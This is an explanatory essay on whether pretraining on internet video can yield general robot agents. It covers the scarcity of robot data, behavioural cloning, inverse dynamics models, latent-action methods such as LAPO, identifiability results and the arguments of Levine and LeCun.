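# Can pretraining on internet video produce general agents, as pretraining on text produced language models?

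## The claim, and what would count as success

Video pretraining is an approach to building agents, meaning systems that act, such as robots that handle objects or software that operates a computer. Engineers first train a neural network on a large collection of video, much of it showing people doing things, and then adapt the network to control a particular machine. The approach is modeled on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that people had already written for other purposes. Through that one task, a language model acquires a wide range of abilities that nobody trained individually. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist.

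In *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) proposed that models that generate video would come to serve physical tasks as language models already serve digital ones. They credited the success of language models partly to the format of text, which can hold almost any kind of information, and to the fact that almost any task can be written as text to be continued. Video might do the same for physical work. It records shapes, motions and collisions that are hard to describe in words, such as how to tie a knot, and a generated clip can serve as a robot's plan. Video is also plentiful, and by their count YouTube alone holds more than ten thousand years of continuous viewing. However, they noted that language models also improve by acting and receiving feedback, which a stock of recordings does not provide.

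### Why robot data is scarce

The idea attracts roboticists because they lack the data that robots learn from most directly. These data pair what a robot's sensors registered with the command its motors received at that moment. Roboticists usually collect them by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer logs the camera images and the exact commands. To demonstrate making tea, an operator guides two mechanical arms to the kettle, the tap, the cup and the teabag, then repeats the task with the cup somewhere else.

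Collecting robot demonstrations by teleoperation is slow and expensive. *HumanScale* (2026) says it requires a robot, a control rig, a trained operator throughout the session, a staged scene and continuing maintenance, and puts even the low-cost ALOHA station at about 20,000 dollars. *AoE* (2026) puts set-ups with industrial arms above 50,000 dollars per participant. Labour matters as much as equipment. In the cost model of *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, while one person filming their own hands produces about 45 minutes. The person also works faster than the robot, so the gap in completed episodes is wider still, at 38 for teleoperation and 214 for filming. Teleoperators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, which makes them clumsy,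 and Potter understands that only a fraction of what they record is useful for training.

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data comes from an August 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, titled *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a contemporary vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data. Goldberg concluded that, at the rate data was then being collected, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot a training set the size of ChatGPT's.

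This sum is a weak forecast, and Goldberg's purpose was to argue for closing the gap faster. It assumes a constant rate of collection and treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot motion, which nobody has shown. Goldberg also gives a larger figure. Package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years. But all of that data comes from handling parcels, and robot data is short on variety at least as much as volume. Public data remains limited in both. The largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks holds 3,500 hours, under five months of continuous footage, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data*.

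Working robots could in principle collect the remaining data themselves, but they need it before they can do useful work. Simulation helps with walking but much less with handling objects, because small errors in modelling friction and contact determine whether a robot keeps hold of a glass. The other source is recordings of people. Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of his figure for text and images, but he did not consider it a ready solution because recovering precise three-dimensional finger and object motion from flat images is extremely difficult.

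### The terms, with a cup of tea

Suppose someone wants a robot that can make tea in any kitchen. The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. It is written $\pi(a_t \mid o_{\leq t}, l)$, the probability of action $a$ at time $t$ given all observations $o$ so far and an instruction $l$, here "make a cup of tea". An action is a specific movement, such as shifting the wrist two centimetres to the left or closing the gripper.

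**Behavioural cloning** means training the policy to output the action a demonstrator took in the same situation. Engineers adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\leq t}, l)$$

over all recorded demonstrations, so that the operator's actual commands become as probable as possible. Nobody can compute this sum without a record of $a_t$. A film of someone brewing tea supplies the observations and leaves the actions blank, which is why Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, insist that human videos are not "action data" for robots.

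There are ways to fill in the actions missing from video. An **inverse dynamics model** takes two successive observations, such as the kettle on its base and then slightly above it, and infers the action that caused the change. A **latent action** is a code, learned without labels, that represents whatever changed between two frames. The network must compress the change into a code with room for only the essentials, then rebuild the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. A rising kettle may get the same code in a thousand kitchens, but a cat walking past may also get a consistent code of its own, and neither code is yet a motor command.

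A **world model** predicts what will be observed next, ideally given a chosen action. For example, it might predict that water will reach the cup if the robot tilts the kettle by a certain amount. Without the action, it predicts only what usually comes next in videos of people making tea. A **world-action model** predicts future video and the robot's future actions together. A **vision-language-action model** is a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text, which gives it some knowledge of teapots before it has gripped one.

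**Pretraining** is the first training on a large general dataset, such as kitchen videos of every sort. **Post-training** is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task or body, such as fifty teleoperated rounds of tea-making on that robot. Post-training has to bridge the **embodiment gap**, the difference between human and robot bodies that prevents a robot from copying human movements directly. For example, a person can pick up a teabag by pinching its string between their fingertips, but a gripper with two flat jaws needs another approach. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a camera on a person's head and one on a robot record the same task from different positions.

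The outcome that usually follows an action in videos can also differ from what happens when a robot takes that action itself. An **intervention**, written $do(a)$, is setting a variable by one's own action, as opposed to seeing it take that value. In videos, pouring is nearly always followed by good tea, because people pour once the water has boiled. The heat of the water is a **confounder**, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome, because it prompts people to pour and makes the tea good. A robot that has learned only the association between pouring and good tea may pour while the water is still cold, which won't make good tea.

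Last, a **disposition** is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. For example, an agent has one if it always checks for a child's hand near the cup before it pours, whatever the kitchen or kettle.

### Strong, middle and weak readings of the claim

"Video can do for agents what text did for language models" can refer to claims of very different strength. On the **strong reading**, video alone yields an agent that acts, with no recorded robot commands at any stage. This cannot be literally true of a robot, because predicting an image of a lifted kettle does not produce the motor commands to lift it. The strong reading can still hold if engineers write a rule that uses the robot's known geometry to convert the position of a filmed hand into a gripper position, but then part of the work is done by engineering rather than learned from data. The strong reading is easier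 to satisfy for an agent that uses a computer, because people and software use the same mouse and keyboard actions.

On the **middle reading**, video supplies most of the ability, and a little action data makes it usable. Yang and colleagues propose something like this, with a video model producing the plan and an added module, such as an inverse dynamics model, recovering the controls. McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, describe a plausible division of labour in which robot data would teach elementary skills, such as grasping and tilting, and video would teach how to combine them into tasks the robot has never performed. This reading is also the fair comparison with language models, which need some post-training before they are much use as assistants.

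Whether a model needed only "a little" data to learn a task should be judged by counting all the data used to adapt it and any robot data used earlier. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a model to folding cloth with only 20 teleoperated demonstrations of that task. But the adaptation also used 500 human demonstrations filmed to match it, and an earlier stage of training had included about 90 hours of data from real robots.

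On the **weak reading**, video is one useful ingredient among several. McCarthy and colleagues formally define roughly this goal for their field, which is to get a better policy by combining a video dataset with a robot dataset than by using the robot dataset alone. An experiment that adds video and reports a higher success rate therefore supports only the weak reading. To support the middle reading, experimenters would have to keep the action data small and fixed, add video, and find that the policy can do a wider range of tasks.

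### Web video, egocentric video and labelled video

Like "can", "video" could mean several things in this question. **Web video** is video published online for people to watch. It is mostly edited and filmed from an observer's viewpoint, with no record of the actions taken. A tea tutorial, for example, might cut from the kettle to the full cup. HowTo100M, a research collection of instructional YouTube clips, is one example of a web video dataset. Like text, web video already exists in large quantities and was made for purposes other than training models.

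**Egocentric video** comes from a camera worn by the person acting, so it shows hands and objects close up, usually in one unbroken take. Some of it is on the web, but companies now pay people to record much more. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026), a CNN report, describes one firm, Micro1, that receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 contributors. Micro1's vice president for robotics data thinks the field needs "probably billions of hours". The Chinese retailer JD plans to gather 10 million hours within two years from as many as 600,000 people, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. That would be some 1,100 years of footage, about one per cent of Goldberg's 100,000 years. One supplier told CNN, though, that only about half of what contractors send in is usable, and the head of a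 Singapore robotics firm, quoted in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, thought the useful part of an hour might be five minutes or less.

**Video with action labels** includes a record of how the hands moved. Sensors may measure the movement during filming, or software may infer it from the pictures afterwards. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of egocentric video labelled this way. The labels describe a human wrist and fingers, not a robot's motors, and inferred labels can be wrong. Sun and colleagues checked the timing and geometry of labelled clips. If a clip failed but the filmed interaction was still valid, they kept it as plain video.

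Success with labelled video does not show that unlabelled video would have worked. Training on labelled video is close to ordinary behavioural cloning with a cheaper demonstrator, because the actions, which are hard to infer from web video, have already been identified before training starts. Success with unlabelled egocentric footage would be stronger evidence, but someone commissioned that footage. It might show that a company can buy the missing data, but not that the internet already contained it, as it did for text. Success with web video, in turn, would not guarantee that a model had learned what egocentric footage can teach. The model might learn what kettles are for and how people make tea, but almost nothing about the finger placement that a head-mounted camera would have recorded.

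### What success would require

A robot can be useful without being general. Engineers might, for example, build an excellent tea-making robot from 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations. Language models were remarkable for a particular kind of generality, and an agent would have to match it in a few respects to deserve the comparison.

A general agent would have to manage tasks for which nobody deliberately collected data, though the internet may already contain examples. Text from the web included translations before anyone asked a language model to translate, and video from the web surely includes people using stovetop coffee pots. The tea robot passes if it can make coffee in such a pot although no one gathered demonstrations for that purpose. Handling a new cup or a new kitchen is a much lower bar. The tests by Sun and colleagues on objects and rooms missing from the robot data are informative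 about transfer from people to robots, but they don't meet this condition because human demonstrators filmed those objects and rooms on purpose. Even web video will have gaps, since McCarthy and colleagues expect it to cover some useful work, such as certain factory tasks, only thinly.

It would also have to adapt from few examples. The robot should be able to learn to open an unfamiliar kettle with a locking lid from a handful of demonstrations, or a single video of someone opening it, without another large round of teleoperation.

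The remaining requirement is predictable improvement with scale. Language-model developers found "scaling laws", regular relations by which performance improves with more computation, parameters and data, so a curve fitted to small training runs gives some idea of how a larger one will perform. For an agent, the vertical axis should show how often the robot completes the task when it has to deal with the results of its own actions, which researchers call closed-loop evaluation. Error in predicting a filmed person's next hand movement is easier to measure, but it could fall smoothly for years while the robot keeps failing at the task. The choice of horizontal axis matters too, because Sun and colleagues found that adding hours of the same few chores improved different abilities from adding hours of new ones.

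## Why predicting text taught models to act, and how video differs

### A written token is also an action

When someone writes "boil the kettle" in a recipe, each word is both a choice the writer made and what a reader sees. Text therefore records observations and actions in a single stream, so a model can learn to imitate writers without a separate record of what they did.

In training, a language model adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

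$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. Now treat the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. Minimising this loss is then the same as maximising $\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\leq t})$, which is behavioural cloning. The instruction $l$ needs no special handling, because it is just more text. The effect of each action is trivial to predict as well, since adding a token to a page always gives the old page plus that token.

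Predicting text teaches a model to act only by producing text. Learning to write "tilt the kettle" doesn't teach it to tilt one. But people do much of their work by writing text, including code, commands and email, and a computer carries out a typed command whether it came from a person or a model. The model's imitation is also incomplete, because writers know things they don't write down. Someone who writes "it's raining" has usually looked outside, while the model has to produce the sentence without that information.

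### How predicting video sums out the action

For video, let $o$ be the current frame, $o'$ the next one and $a$ whatever the filmed person did in between. The person might have done any of several things, so the probability of the next frame is a sum over all of them:

$$p(o' \mid o) = \sum_a p(a, o' \mid o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, p(o' \mid o, a).$$

A video model learns to predict the next observation $o'$ from the current one $o$, and that probability is a sum over possible actions $a$: $p(o' \mid o) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, p(o' \mid o, a)$. The first factor, $\pi(a \mid o)$, describes what people tend to do in that situation, and the second, $p(o' \mid o, a)$, describes how the world responds. A robot needs the first to imitate people and the second to plan for itself, but the video model trains only on the sum. In text, the action is adding a token, and only one token turns the current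 text into the next text. The sum therefore has a single nonzero term, and $p(o' \mid o)$ equals $\pi(a \mid o)$.

Suppose a kettle has two buttons on the side facing away from the camera, one that boils the water and one that only keeps it warm. In a large set of home videos, the water boils 80 per cent of the time. This could be because the left button boils the water and people press it 80 per cent of the time, or because the right button does and people press that one 80 per cent of the time. A model that gives boiling a probability of 80 per cent predicts equally well in both cases. More video of the same kind would never show which button boils the water, so a robot would still have to guess which one to press.

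Video usually shows something of the actions people take. For example, a finger on the left button is good evidence that the person pressed it. Engineers can try to infer actions that the video doesn't show clearly, for instance with an inverse dynamics model. But a model trained only on frames still outputs frames. It is also a behavioural clone, though of someone who makes videos and whose "action" is to produce the next frame.

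Yang and colleagues, who proposed that video could do for physical tasks what text did for digital ones, acknowledge that a model that learns behaviour and physical dynamics together may fail to distinguish changes caused by someone's action from changes that would have happened anyway. They also trained a network on sessions of the video game Minecraft in which observations alternated with the players' recorded actions. Because the data included actions, the network could serve as a policy, predicting the player's next action from a sequence that ended in an observation, or as a world model, predicting the next observation from a sequence that ended in an action. MineDojo, a much larger Minecraft collection, has more than 300,000 hours of play with transcripts of speech but no game actions, which Yang and colleagues say makes it difficult to train either kind of model on it.

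### Where the training loss goes

Even when the action leaves clear traces in the picture, those traces are a very small part of what a video model has to predict. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte for each red, green and blue value, takes 921,600 bytes. A robot command might take 14 bytes, made up of six two-byte numbers for moving and turning the gripper and one for opening or closing it. If a model had to predict both together, with every byte counting equally, the command would make up about 0.0015 per cent of the total.

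Raw bytes exaggerate the imbalance, because most of a frame repeats the one before it. A fairer comparison asks how much knowing the command could improve the prediction of the next frame. Write $H(o' \mid o)$ for the average number of bits it takes to specify the next frame given the current one. Then

$$H(o' \mid o) - H(o' \mid o, a) \;\leq\; H(a \mid o) \;\leq\; 112 \text{ bits},$$

because a 14-byte command holds 112 bits and cannot reveal more about the frame than it contains. As a rough yardstick, video compressed to two megabits per second at 30 frames per second uses about 67,000 bits per frame. On that scale, a model with no information about the command would be worse off by at most 0.17 per cent. It could gain more by improving its predictions of steam and reflections.

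Some errors in generated video look like consequences of this. Yang and colleagues describe objects that appear or vanish at random, and suggest that small objects may count for less in the loss than large backgrounds. They also describe a cup that jumps into a robot's hand, perhaps because the training videos had too few frames per second to show the grasp, which a robot needs to see to learn to pick up cups.

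A model can still learn things that account for only a small share of its loss. Given enough text, language models learn many facts that barely change their average loss. The arithmetic suggests that video will teach control slowly, along with much that control does not require, whereas in text all of the loss comes from predicting choices that a writer made.

### Levine's argument that text is already abstracted

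Sergey Levine, a UC Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, attributes the difference to where text comes from. In his 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, he examines the tempting inference that because language models develop abilities resembling those of the human mind by a simple learning procedure, perhaps the mind learns by a similar one. This would raise the hope that a model trained on video would learn about the physical world as people do through experience.

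Levine suggests instead that language models may have acquired their abilities by copying the products of human thought, without learning about the world the way people had to. He describes their training as an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The people who wrote the text had already learned to divide the world into concepts such as kettles, cups and reasons for boiling water. A video model has to find such concepts for itself, which in Levine's view explains why predicting video had not produced the same results.

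In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine illustrated the problem with a camera pointed out of a window at pedestrians, cars, water and moving clouds. A model could improve its predictions by learning how people behave in crowds or how ice particles move in the clouds. It could put enormous effort into the clouds and never learn about the pedestrians. Levine said that text, by contrast, has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

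Levine made a similar point about purpose. He thinks someone would learn poorly by watching recordings of all kinds of sport for a year and only then finding out that they had to play tennis. A person who knows from the start that they will play tennis can look for what matters, such as how players position their feet before a serve.

But the tennis example also gives Levine a reason for optimism, because a robot's task can focus its perception. He pointed to psychology experiments in which people concentrating on a task fail to notice irrelevant things directly in front of them. A model that has already learned to control robots might therefore learn better from video than one that starts with video, because it has some basis for picking out what is relevant. Language models were trained in the opposite order, with broad prediction first and purposeful behaviour afterwards. Another way to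 use the same idea would be to train on robot data and video together from the start.

Levine's evidence for the optimistic half is limited. He told Patel that adding web data to robot training already helps robots generalise, but "web data" can include images and text as well as video. He also said focusing on a goal would not solve everything.

Patel also objected that the internet contained examples of abilities that nobody had deliberately collected for language models, whereas robot companies gather their data task by task. Levine replied that new abilities also come from combining old ones. For example, language models can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, although people use that alphabet almost exclusively for the pronunciation of single words. Similarly, he reported that one of his company's robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts while folding laundry, then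 threw the second back into the bin. It did the same when the team repeated the test. However, these robots had learned from data with recorded actions, so the example supports Levine's view of behavioural cloning at scale more than it supports video pretraining.

Levine's historical observation still has support. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, says that the success of language pretraining has not carried over as well to vision. It proposes pretraining on video to close the gap, hypothesizing that this teaches models useful things about structure and motion. The gap alone does not show that Levine's explanation is correct, since video models might also need more computation or better training methods.

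### The case for learning from what the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who ran Meta's AI lab for 12 years, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the sheer quantity of visual data. On a slide from March 2024, LeCun (2024) put the training text of a large language model at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read it. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a data scientist's blog post, sets out the other side of LeCun's comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each eye has a million optic nerve fibres and each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, the child has received

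$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes},$$

or roughly 50 times as much as the language model.

By 2026, LeCun put both the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual experience at about $10^{14}$ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His estimate for text had risen fivefold and his estimate for the child had fallen tenfold, as it would if each optic nerve fibre carried one byte per second. The comparison is only a rough guide when the estimates shift this much, but it still shows that four years of seeing can deliver as many bytes as 400,000 years of reading.

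A dataset's size in bytes does not measure how much a learner can use, though. Levine made this point about his own company's robot recordings, which take up an enormous number of bytes but probably contain little information because each moment closely resembles the last. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. As Le describes LeCun's argument, a model needs redundancy to learn by predicting one part of its data from another.

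A more serious problem for anyone who wants to build an agent is that a child acts as well as watches. She turns her head, reaches for a cup and drops it, and her brain issues the commands for each of those movements. In this respect, her 16,000 hours are more like robot data than like YouTube. Goldberg estimates that there are 35,000 years of YouTube video, which is about 19,000 times as many hours as the child has had, so if passive viewing were enough, a lack of footage would hardly be the obstacle.

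LeCun does not argue for predicting every pixel of that footage, and on this point he is close to Levine. He says that a model trained to do so produces a blurry average. The reason follows from the formula for video. If engineers score a single predicted frame by its squared error, the best prediction is the mean of all possible next frames,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, \mathbb{E}[o' \mid o, a].$$

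When a person might move a kettle left or right, the average of the possible future frames shows two faint kettles. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts only an abstract representation of the scene, so it can discard unpredictable details. Levine thinks text already contains useful abstractions, while LeCun expects a model to learn them from video.

Many current video generators avoid the blur in another way, by starting from random noise and refining it step by step into one sharp frame out of the many possible ones. That frame might show the kettle moving left, but the model has still only sampled from the same mixture and hasn't learned which motor command would move the kettle left.

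The abstraction that Levine values can be a drawback for a robot, because it leaves out the details of movement that Yang and colleagues want from video. They add that video could give different robots a common format. Machines with different joints and sensors usually cannot share data, but they can all use images of a task.

Their proposal is weaker on coverage. They say that the internet generally contains the text needed to solve a typical language task, but often lacks the equivalent video, because people post what others want to watch. Few viewers want hours of footage of flowing water, though a model of fluids might need it. The models of the time also produced instructional clips that were too short or generic to answer a question fully. Both limits could shrink as people record more video and models improve, but reducing the first depends on people filming things they have so far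 had little reason to film.

### What happened when one model learned from both

Some of these arguments can now be checked against experimental results. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University co-authored by LeCun, trained models on text and visual data without starting from a finished language model. The standard version had 2.3 billion parameters. It learned to predict the next token in text and the next frame in video, which it saw at one frame per second.

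Adding video did little harm to the model's language ability. A model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and a similar amount of video was slightly better at predicting unseen web text than one trained on the text alone, and slightly worse on a less familiar collection of text. In separate runs that varied the amount of each kind of data, adding text improved image generation, while adding visual data barely changed performance on text. This asymmetry fits Levine's claim that text contains ready-made abstractions. Tong and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the image tests start from written descriptions, so a better grasp of language helps directly.

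They also tested the model on robot navigation, which is closer to action. The model had to predict what a moving robot's camera would see after a movement, given four earlier frames and the movement written as ordinary text, with numbers for distance and rotation. To plan a route, the researchers sampled possible sequences of movements and searched for the one whose predicted final view looked most like a picture of the destination. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of video without captions or actions produced better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Adding video helped more than adding captioned images or text.

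In a further experiment, Tong and colleagues held the training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance levelled off once that share reached about 1 per cent. General training seems to have taught the model how scenes change, and a small amount of labelled data was enough to connect those changes to particular movements. The middle reading of the claim predicts this kind of result.

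This result comes from a favourable case, however. When a robot turns, almost every pixel changes and gives evidence of the action, but when a gripper closes on the string of a teabag, only a few dozen pixels may do so. The study scored planned routes, which is an easier test than having a robot drive them and deal with its own mistakes. One per cent of 200 billion tokens is also still 2 billion, which a robot company might struggle to collect for a new machine. The model also processed frames through an existing image encoder, SigLIP 2, that had learned from images paired with text, so it had some human abstraction to draw on before training on video began.

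Tong and colleagues also estimated how the best amount of training data grows with the computation available. It grew roughly as computation to the power of 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. They calculate that, relative to text, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much visual data as one with 1 billion, and a model with 1 trillion would need 51 times as much. A design in which each token uses only part of the network reduced the difference between the exponents from 0.10 to 0.05.

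This need for data is consistent with much of the visual loss falling on irrelevant detail, but it is not direct evidence for that. Tong and colleagues measured the visual loss on still images, and the figures for the largest models are extrapolations. They also studied only pretraining, so the curves describe how well models predict images. A robot's success at a task might follow a different curve.

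### How far the contrast with text holds

Text records its writers' actions less faithfully than the equivalence with behavioural cloning suggests. Writers delete sentences and move paragraphs, and a published proof seldom includes the failed attempts. A language model learns to produce the finished text from beginning to end, although the writer often didn't work in that order. But the finished text is still a sequence of actions that the model can carry out, and the resulting proof is just as good. A robot may not be able to follow an edited film in the same way, because no movement of its arm corresponds to a cut between two shots.

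Language models also needed more than pretraining to become useful agents. A raw model imitates everyone who might have written the text so far. If $w$ stands for the kind of writer, its prediction is itself a mixture:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, w).$$

Given a question, a language model may answer it or write four more questions, as an exam writer would. Its predictions therefore also average over the possibilities for who is writing and why. Reinforcement learning from human ratings, one of the forms of feedback Yang and colleagues had in mind, was easier to start because the model could already output the actions this training needed. Training only had to make the useful ones more likely. A video model adapted to a robot must learn to produce a new kind of output before anyone can improve its choices in the same way.

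The contrast is weakest where video contains text. People in instructional videos often say what they are doing, and "now turn down the heat" labels an action, even if it does not specify how far to turn the knob. Levine told Patel that his team, while working on a model called π0.5, found that similarly coarse instructions could improve a robot. They stood next to it and told it what to do next, such as putting a cup in the sink. This worked only once the robot was competent enough to follow the instructions, and it had first learned from people teleoperating it. Narrated video might teach such a robot which steps to take and in what order, if it had learned the movements from another source.

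## Recovering the actions that video leaves out

Narration describes actions only coarsely, but the footage often shows the details of a movement. Researchers recover the actions in two main ways. They can train an inverse dynamics model on a few recordings that include the actions taken and use it to label the remaining video, or learn latent actions from unlabelled video and map these to real commands afterwards.

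### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

Engineers start with a small dataset $D_L$ in which each entry holds an observation, the action taken and the next observation. They fit the inverse dynamics model by minimising

$$-\sum_{D_L} \log p_\phi(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}).$$

Researchers then run the model over a much larger collection of unlabelled video, use the actions it predicts as labels, and train a policy on this labelled video by behavioural cloning. The Minecraft agent VPT learned this way from online gameplay videos.

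The method is worthwhile only if inferring an action takes fewer labelled examples than predicting one. It usually does, because the inverse model sees what happened next. When a person stands in front of a kettle and a cup, a policy has to predict which one they will pick up, and that depends on a goal the picture may not show. The inverse model also receives the following frame, in which the kettle is in the air. In terms of information,

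$$H(a \mid o, o') \leq H(a \mid o),$$

so seeing the next frame can only reduce the average uncertainty about the action.

In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in simple mazes. If an agent's position changes by one square to the right, it must have moved right, so a linear classifier can learn the inverse model perfectly. A policy has to learn the route through the whole maze. When the goal moved between episodes, the inverse model reached perfect accuracy without the goal's location as an input, but a behavioural clone without that input could not. In an open grid where several routes were equally short, clones trained on little data did worse as the demonstrators chose more randomly among those routes. Policies trained on inferred labels were hardly affected, because each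 move could still be inferred from the change in position.

The advantage varied more in Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Inferred labels helped greatly in nine games and little or not at all in the other seven. On average, they helped more in games where the agent moves only when the player presses a button than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms. A kitchen is more like the second group, since water keeps flowing and lids fall without anyone moving them.

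Bayes' rule shows what the inverse model relies on:

$$p(a \mid o, o') = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)\, p(o' \mid o, a)}{p(o' \mid o)}.$$

If only one action could have produced the next frame, the demonstrators' habits, $\pi(a \mid o)$, don't affect the inferred action. But if two actions would have produced it equally often, the model predicts whichever was more common in the labelled set, which may be wrong for people with other habits. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020), an earlier study of a related method, found that inverse models could not always reach perfect accuracy.

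Recovering actions from human video is also harder for robots than for Minecraft agents, which use the same controls as human players. A model fitted to one player's key presses can therefore label another player's video. A robot's labelled recordings pair pictures of a robot arm with motor commands, so an inverse model fitted to them has no examples of human hands, and a human hand has no such commands to recover. Engineers can instead have a video model generate footage of the robot doing the task and apply the inverse model to that footage, as Yang and colleagues propose in using video as a plan. Morin and colleagues show that, with unlimited unlabelled video and large enough networks, this produces the same policy as labelling the video first. But the generated footage has to show the robot's own body making movements it can actually make.

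### Learning a code for what changed

Latent actions avoid the need for labels during the first stage of training. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced a method called LAPO that trains two networks together. The encoder $g_\phi$ sees two successive frames and produces a code, $z_t = g_\phi(o_t, o_{t+1})$. The decoder $f_\theta$ sees only the first frame and the code, and tries to rebuild the second frame. Training minimises

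$$\sum_t \lVert o_{t+1} - f_\theta(o_t, z_t) \rVert^2.$$

Without a limit on the code, the encoder could copy all of $o_{t+1}$ into $z_t$ and the decoder could copy it back out. The error would be zero, but the code would be useless as an action. Schmidt and Jiang therefore limited the code's capacity with what they call an information bottleneck. Since the decoder already has the first frame, the best use of that capacity is to describe the change. In a game where only the player's button press determines what changes, the button press is a very short description of the change.

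LAPO also replaces each code with the nearest entry in a limited codebook, a step called vector quantisation. This pushes the encoder to reuse an entry for similar changes in different scenes, so one entry can stand for "move right" throughout a game.

The researchers next train a policy to predict the code from the current frame alone, which is behavioural cloning with codes in place of commands. They then use a small labelled dataset to train a decoder that turns codes into real actions. Schmidt and Jiang tested the method on expert play from the Procgen games. The codes often formed clusters that matched the true actions, and with about 200 labelled transitions the policy beat an agent trained by trial and error for 4 million steps.

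LAPO uses the labels to learn to decode the codes its policy predicts. Morin and colleagues instead used them to learn to decode the codes that the encoder infers from pairs of frames, then labelled all the video with the resulting actions and trained a new policy. This consistently did better than LAPO in the same games, for the same reason that inverse models are easier to learn. However, both latent methods tended to do worse than simpler ones when labels were plentiful.

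*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applies the idea to vision-language-action models. Its method, LAPA, uses an encoder to label each video transition with a code, then trains a pretrained vision-language model to predict that code from the current image and a written instruction. The model might learn to associate "lift the kettle" with a certain code in a certain scene before it is trained on any robot commands. LAPA can use any raw video that comes with instructions, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether an action means a joint angle or a gripper position.

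Later methods build on stronger video models or train over longer sequences. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) starts both the encoder and the decoder from the same pretrained video generator. Most methods train codes on one transition at a time, but in use each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, so a small error that may not matter over one frame can build up. *ReLAP* (2026) therefore trains the codes to remain useful over a sequence of the model's own predictions.

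### When the code matches the true action

Researchers call the true action identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Video without action labels can determine it only up to a change of names. For the kettle whose two buttons are hidden from the camera, a latent action model can learn one code for boiling and another for keeping warm if each button always works. But the video doesn't show which code belongs to the left button, and a single labelled press would be enough to match the codes to the buttons.

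*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proved that an idealised version of LAPO recovers the actions in this sense under certain conditions. The current frame and the action must fully determine the next frame, and the effect of each action must vary smoothly with the scene. Different actions must also have visibly different results in every situation.

The remaining conditions concern when people take each action. If the situations in which an action occurs fall into separate groups, a code may mean "left" in one group and "right" in the other. Two actions also need to occur in some of the same situations. If people only tilt kettles in kitchens and only turn steering wheels in cars, one code could serve for both, because the decoder can infer the action from the picture. Demonstrators also need to vary what they do in a given situation. If an expert always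 does the same thing in the same situation, the decoder can predict the next frame without any code, so the encoder doesn't need to record the action.

Chance makes it harder to recover actions from video. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a television that changes channel in a video. Someone off-screen may be using a remote control, or the set may be broken. Likewise, if the kettle boils in only 80 per cent of clips, people may be pressing the boil button only that often, or they may be pressing it every time with a faulty switch that fails one time in five. Schur proves that video alone is generally not enough to distinguish such explanations when it comes from one source with one pattern of behaviour.

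Schur's solution is to record who is acting. If different households use identical kettles but boil water at different rates, the difference must come from what the people do. For each household $e$,

$$p(o' \mid o, e) = \sum_a \pi_e(a \mid o)\, p(o' \mid o, a),$$

where only the habits $\pi_e$ vary and the response of the world stays the same. With sufficiently varied demonstrators and a known number of actions, these equations determine both factors up to the names of the actions, and a few labels then supply the names.

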